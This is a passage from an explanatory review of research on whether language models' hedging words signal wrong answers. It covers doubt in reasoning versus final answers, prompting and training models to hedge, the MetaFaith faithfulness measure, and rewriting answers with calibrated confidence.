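| Small model, filtered training text | 19.6% | 0.15 | 1.34 (0.96–1.95) |

All three models used more of these phrases when they were wrong, though for the last one the difference could be due to chance. More frequent self-correction in wrong answers is what error tracking would look like, although Singh and colleagues describe the higher ratios as "miscalibration". The phrases were still of little use for spotting errors, because the models were wrong in more than 80% of cases. If the larger model's ratio were a likelihood ratio, a sign of self-correction would raise the chance of an error from 84.5% to only about 89%.

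The number of phrases also depended heavily on the training text. The small models learned from reasoning written by the larger model, which had seen the correct diagnosis. That reasoning often mentioned "the ground truth". One small model copied this and stated a supposed ground truth in a third of its answers, usually the wrong disease. When the researchers removed such phrases from the training text, self-corrections fell from 0.83 to 0.15 per answer, while accuracy rose slightly. A model can therefore sound much more or less doubtful without a matching change in how often it is wrong.

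### When only the reasoning sounds unsure

Testoni and Calixto quote part of DeepSeek's reply to a question about what kind of heart murmur a tall young man with ripping chest pain is likely to have. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Wait" at least three times as it went back and forth between possible causes, and it wrongly concluded that none of the options was a diastolic murmur. Its final answer supported a systolic murmur in two plain sentences, with no sign of the earlier doubt.

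If a model considers an alternative in its reasoning and rules it out for good reasons, it is right to leave that doubt out of its final answer. But the omission is misleading if answers that follow doubtful reasoning are still more likely to be wrong than other answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Its reasoning contains doubt for 15 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones, while its final wording contains a hedge in 2 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. The hedges don't help a reader spot errors, because 20% of the answers are wrong with or without one. The doubt in the reasoning, which the final wording mostly leaves out, would help, because 43% of the answers with it are wrong, compared with 8% of the others.

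Researchers can find such a loss only by scoring both the reasoning and the final wording of the same answers. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues did this with their diagnostic agent, and hedging predicted errors better in its reasoning than in its short final diagnosis. The study of 11 specialties and the one on rare diseases didn't count hedges in final answers, so they show only that reasoning can contain a signal of likely error.

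Even a clear loss would not mean that the model was hiding its doubts or could have stated them accurately. The regression on DeepSeek's reasoning needed hundreds of answers marked right or wrong to weight each feature, and the weights for s1.1 were different. A hospital with access to a model's reasoning or probabilities could use them to choose which answers a doctor should review, but it would first have to set a cutoff using marked answers from the same kind of case.

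## Whether asking or training models to hedge makes hedges informative

Models' internal confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones better than their wording does, as the medical studies of token probabilities found. Developers could try to close that gap by telling models to hedge when unsure, training them to do so, or rewriting their answers afterwards. All three make models sound less certain, but this helps readers only if the added hedges fall mostly on wrong answers.

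### An instruction to hedge

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao and colleagues, September 2025) tested the simplest approach by adding a sentence to its default prompt that told the model to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging" its answer. The paper's trained mapper then scored how confident each answer sounded.

The table shows the AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. It also gives results for percentages the models stated when asked and for repeated sampling (agreement among several answers to the same question).

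| Model | Default wording | Told to hedge | Stated percentage | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
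| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | – |

The instruction raised the AUROC of all nine models. It also raised the AUROC of a tenth, Qwen3 235B, from 0.51 to 0.70. The average for the ten rose from 0.56 to 0.68. As of December 2026, all ten are at least a generation old.

The gains were similar on two easier question sets. GPT-5 mini's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.60 on NQ-Open and from 0.57 to 0.67 on PopQA. On both sets, however, its stated percentages (0.74 and 0.79) and repeated sampling (0.71 and 0.81) did clearly better.

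Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need an explicit prompt to express it in hedges. That fits Claude Sonnet 4 but not GPT-5, whose hedges stayed close to chance even with the instruction. GPT-5's percentages reached 0.72, so it had useful information that its hedges didn't reflect. Its hedges improved substantially when it could use roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

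### When declining counts as doubt

Some of the gain may come from models declining more often rather than from better hedges, because these AUROCs count each declined question as zero confidence.

GPT-5 mini was right on about 20% of SimpleQA questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, it answered 20 correctly and 38 wrongly, all in the same tone and without hedging, and declined the other 42. Its AUROC would be 0.76, the value it had with default wording. If it also declined seven of the 38 it got wrong, its AUROC would rise to 0.81, the value it had when told to hedge. Declining could also explain why its default AUROC was so much lower on the two easier sets, where it had less reason to decline.

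The calibration scores, which exclude abstentions, also improved. Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it almost certainly expressed less confidence in the answers it gave. But an overconfident model can get the same improvement by expressing less confidence in every answer, right or wrong, which does not improve its AUROC.

An AUROC for the answered questions alone would show how much the hedges contributed. An AUROC gain as large as Claude Sonnet 4's 0.20 is unlikely to come entirely from abstentions, but the published figures don't rule it out.

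### Training a model to hedge by default

Few people add an instruction about hedging to their questions, so Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to hedge under the default prompt.

They asked the model each of 200 SimpleQA questions ten times and sorted the questions into five levels of confidence by how well its answers agreed. For each question, they collected 40 sentences that larger models had written at the matching level. They then trained Qwen on the resulting 8,000 pairs of questions and sentences, and left those 200 questions out of the tests.

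| Qwen3 8B | SimpleQA, AUROC | NQ-Open, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Default wording | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Told to hedge | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Default prompt after training | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Stated percentage | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.75 | 0.73 |

On NQ-Open, the wording of a single answer from the trained model was as informative as repeated sampling. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, training helped less than telling the original model to hedge. The trained model also remained far too confident there, with an ECE of 0.76, down from 0.78 before training.

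Abstentions complicate this result as well. The lowest of the five levels was refusing to answer, so the training taught the model to decline as well as to hedge. If it declined 47% of the NQ-Open questions it didn't get right and worded all its answers alike, it would also score 0.73.

The training sentences have another drawback. The larger models that wrote them were given the correct answer, but the level of confidence came from Qwen's own answers, which could be wrong. When Qwen kept giving the same wrong answer, the training sentence stated the correct answer confidently. That may teach Qwen the fact, but it doesn't teach Qwen to doubt its answers to the kind of question it gets confidently wrong.

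### Faithful calibration

Training on a model's own confidence can also aim to make its wording match that confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers call this faithful calibration. Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a way to measure it in their 2024 paper *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They tested proprietary models on two sets of short questions and found that hedges failed to match internal confidence whatever the prompt.

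Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. They scored each claim in an answer for decisiveness, meaning how sure it sounds, and for internal confidence, meaning how well it agrees with 20 further answers to the same question. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

Faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If a model gives the same wrong drug dose every time someone asks and never hedges, its internal confidence and decisiveness are both 1, so its faithfulness score is a perfect 1. A hedge would help the reader but lower the score. Even perfectly faithful wording can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the model's internal confidence does.

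Wording that matches the results of repeated sampling can still be useful. In Testoni and Calixto's medical study, repeated sampling separated right from wrong answers in nearly every specialty, so wording that matched it would have tracked error there.

Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models often did not hedge, even when their internal confidence was low. Their average faithfulness ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four short instructions for each dataset, average faithfulness ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

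In MetaFaith, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a longer instruction that describes the model receiving it as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. The developer adds this to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question. On PopQA, it raised GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 with a short instruction to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Accuracy hardly changed. All the models tested are well out of date by December 2026.

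Most of the gain for GPT-4o mini and Llama came from more detailed advice on how to hedge, since both still scored about 0.69 when Liu, Yona and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness and kept the guidance on hedging. The researchers nonetheless consider that description crucial.

A more serious weakness is that the score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence from 0 to 1. If a model makes one claim per answer and its confidence covers that whole range, it scores 0.5 by always sounding certain. It scores 0.75 by always sounding half sure, because its wording is then off by 0.25 on average. GPT-4o mini also scored 0.75 with MetaFaith, so its score doesn't show that it hedged more when its confidence was lower.

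A correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence would help to show whether the hedges are informative. Liu, Yona and colleagues calculated one across datasets for the short instructions, and it was weak for 14 of the 16 models. In a separate test, human raters preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from a short instruction, with a win rate of 83%. That preference is not evidence that the hedges fell on wrong answers, since people may well like the more careful wording.

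The study also found that faithfulness and ordinary calibration can diverge. One method for improving calibration has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. This cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. A developer who wants hedges to warn of errors therefore can't just measure faithfulness instead of checking which answers are wrong.

### Rewriting the answer

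Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model as it is and change the wording of its answers afterwards. The best version of their method has four steps:

1. The system asks the model the same question 20 times and groups the replies by meaning. If 18 replies name the same city, the raw confidence in that city is 90%.
2. It corrects this figure using questions whose answers are known. If answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the confidence falls to about 60%.
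3. It looks up five hedges that convey about that much confidence.
4. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrites the answer using those hedges.

The correction in the second step is a logistic regression, where logit(*p*) is the log of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*):

logit(corrected confidence) = *w* × logit(raw confidence) + *b*

The researchers fitted *w* and *b* on 30% of each dataset and tested the system on the rest. As long as *w* is positive, the correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it can make the confidence levels more accurate but can't improve the AUROC. Any gain in AUROC has to come from wording that reflects a better signal.

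The hedge strengths come only indirectly from people. Three small language models, guided by human ratings from Tao and colleagues' survey, rated each hedge in sentences such as "The neighbour is home". On the survey's sentences, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's.

Yeh and colleagues tested five models, including Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which were close to the best models of December 2026. MMLU consists of exam questions, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The table shows the average AUROC.

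| Questions | Default wording | Told to hedge | Rewritten | Agreement among 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

On all three datasets, rewriting beat an instruction to hedge. The MMLU row exaggerates the improvement over ordinary wording, because the default answers there were bare letters. Rewriting also kept most of the information in the agreement scores, except on SQuAD 2.0.

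Calibration improved much more than discrimination. Rewriting cut the ECE by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA. Another version of the method, which took its confidence from the tone of the original answer, cut the ECE by about 40% on each dataset. But its AUROCs were 0.53, 0.49 and 0.60, almost the same as for the default wording. The lower ECE meant that the answers sounded less overconfident overall, but it did not make the wrong ones easier to spot.

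The system also worked with a correction fitted on a different dataset. For the version based on agreement, this cut the average ECE by 30% to 62%, depending on the pair. The models were overconfident on all three datasets, so a correction that lowered confidence on one also helped on the others. Such a correction could hurt on a subject where the model was already cautious enough.

No human readers judged the rewritten answers. The three models that rated the hedges also scored the final wording, so the results show only that the system can match an answer's wording to a target level of confidence, as judged by those models.

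Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a different sense. Their measure is lower, which is better, when the wording would leave readers less surprised to learn whether the answer was right. A confident false belief therefore scores badly on their measure but can score perfectly on MetaFaith's.

### A separate model that sets the hedges

*Don't Pick a Winner* (October 2026) describes a system that partly chooses a language model's hedges for it. The system prompts the model six times to write short factual notes about a question. A small trained network then estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many of the six attempts produced it. The system attaches one of three phrases to each note, gives the notes back to the model, and tells it to use matching hedges in its answer.

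The phrases also depend on how useful a note is for the question, so a phrase doesn't stand for one fixed chance of being right. A useful note with an even chance of being true gets "I believe", while a less relevant one with the same chance gets "I am not sure, but possibly". For a useful note, "I am confident" requires only about a two-in-three chance.

The accuracy of the resulting claims, given earlier, still fell as the wording became weaker, for both Qwen3.5-35B and Llama 3.1 8B.

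The main problem was that the models often did not follow the instruction. Qwen used no epistemic marker in 67% of its answers, and Llama used none in 29%. Qwen's unmarked claims contained about 73% of its errors. Hedged claims contained about 14% of Qwen's errors and about 41% of Llama's. A reader who took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence would have missed most of Qwen's errors.

The phrases affected how the language model used the notes. When the researchers attached "I am confident" to every note, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Llama. They did not test whether people would benefit from the phrases in the same way.

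The network also needed separate training for each language model. The network trained on Qwen's notes had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 for telling Llama's true notes from its false ones. Retraining on Llama's notes raised the AUROC to about 0.83.

The same system can give a more specific warning than "possibly" and tell the reader what to check, by stating that a document contradicts the model's stored knowledge. With Qwen, it reported a conflict on 77% of questions where the researchers had put a wrong answer into the document, and on 13% of those where the document was correct.

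### Evidence within subjects

None of these results shows that a method makes hedges track error within medicine or law. The table lists what each study tested.

| Method | Results separated by | Medical or legal questions | Needs a request to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to hedge | Dataset | None | Yes, with the question |
| Training Qwen3 8B | Dataset | None | No |
| MetaFaith | Dataset | Some, within MMLU | Yes, including a system prompt |
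| Rewriting | Dataset | Some, within MMLU | No, but needs 20 replies |
| Separate confidence model | Wording | A legal test, but not for accuracy by hedge | Yes, in the system's own prompts |

The legal test in *Don't Pick a Winner* used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law. Qwen got 60% of them wrong when it answered from its own knowledge, and the full system did worse than a simple prompt that gave the model the same documents. Better hedging can't supply knowledge a model lacks, but it could still warn readers that an answer may be wrong. The accuracy figures for each hedge come from a different set of questions, so they don't show whether hedges gave that warning on the legal test.

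Separating results by dataset doesn't rule out topic tracking, because each dataset mixes subjects. In the invented example of medical and everyday questions, hedges that tracked only the topic had a pooled AUROC of 0.60. GPT-5 mini's requested hedges scored 0.60 on NQ-Open, and the rewritten answers scored between 0.59 and 0.66. Hedges could score this high just by being more common on the subjects a model knows least about.

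That is probably not the whole explanation in the case of rewriting, which relies on agreement among repeated answers. Such agreement did track error within most medical specialties. There is less reason to doubt the explanation when a model is told to hedge, because the model then decides what to be cautious about.

Fitting the correction separately for each subject would make this harder to judge. If a model were right on 60% of medical questions and 90% of everyday ones, the correction would make its medical answers sound less sure. The hedges would then track topic by design, and only the results within medicine would show whether they also helped readers find the wrong answers. MMLU labels every question by subject, so researchers who have tested these methods on it could calculate those results from answers they already have.
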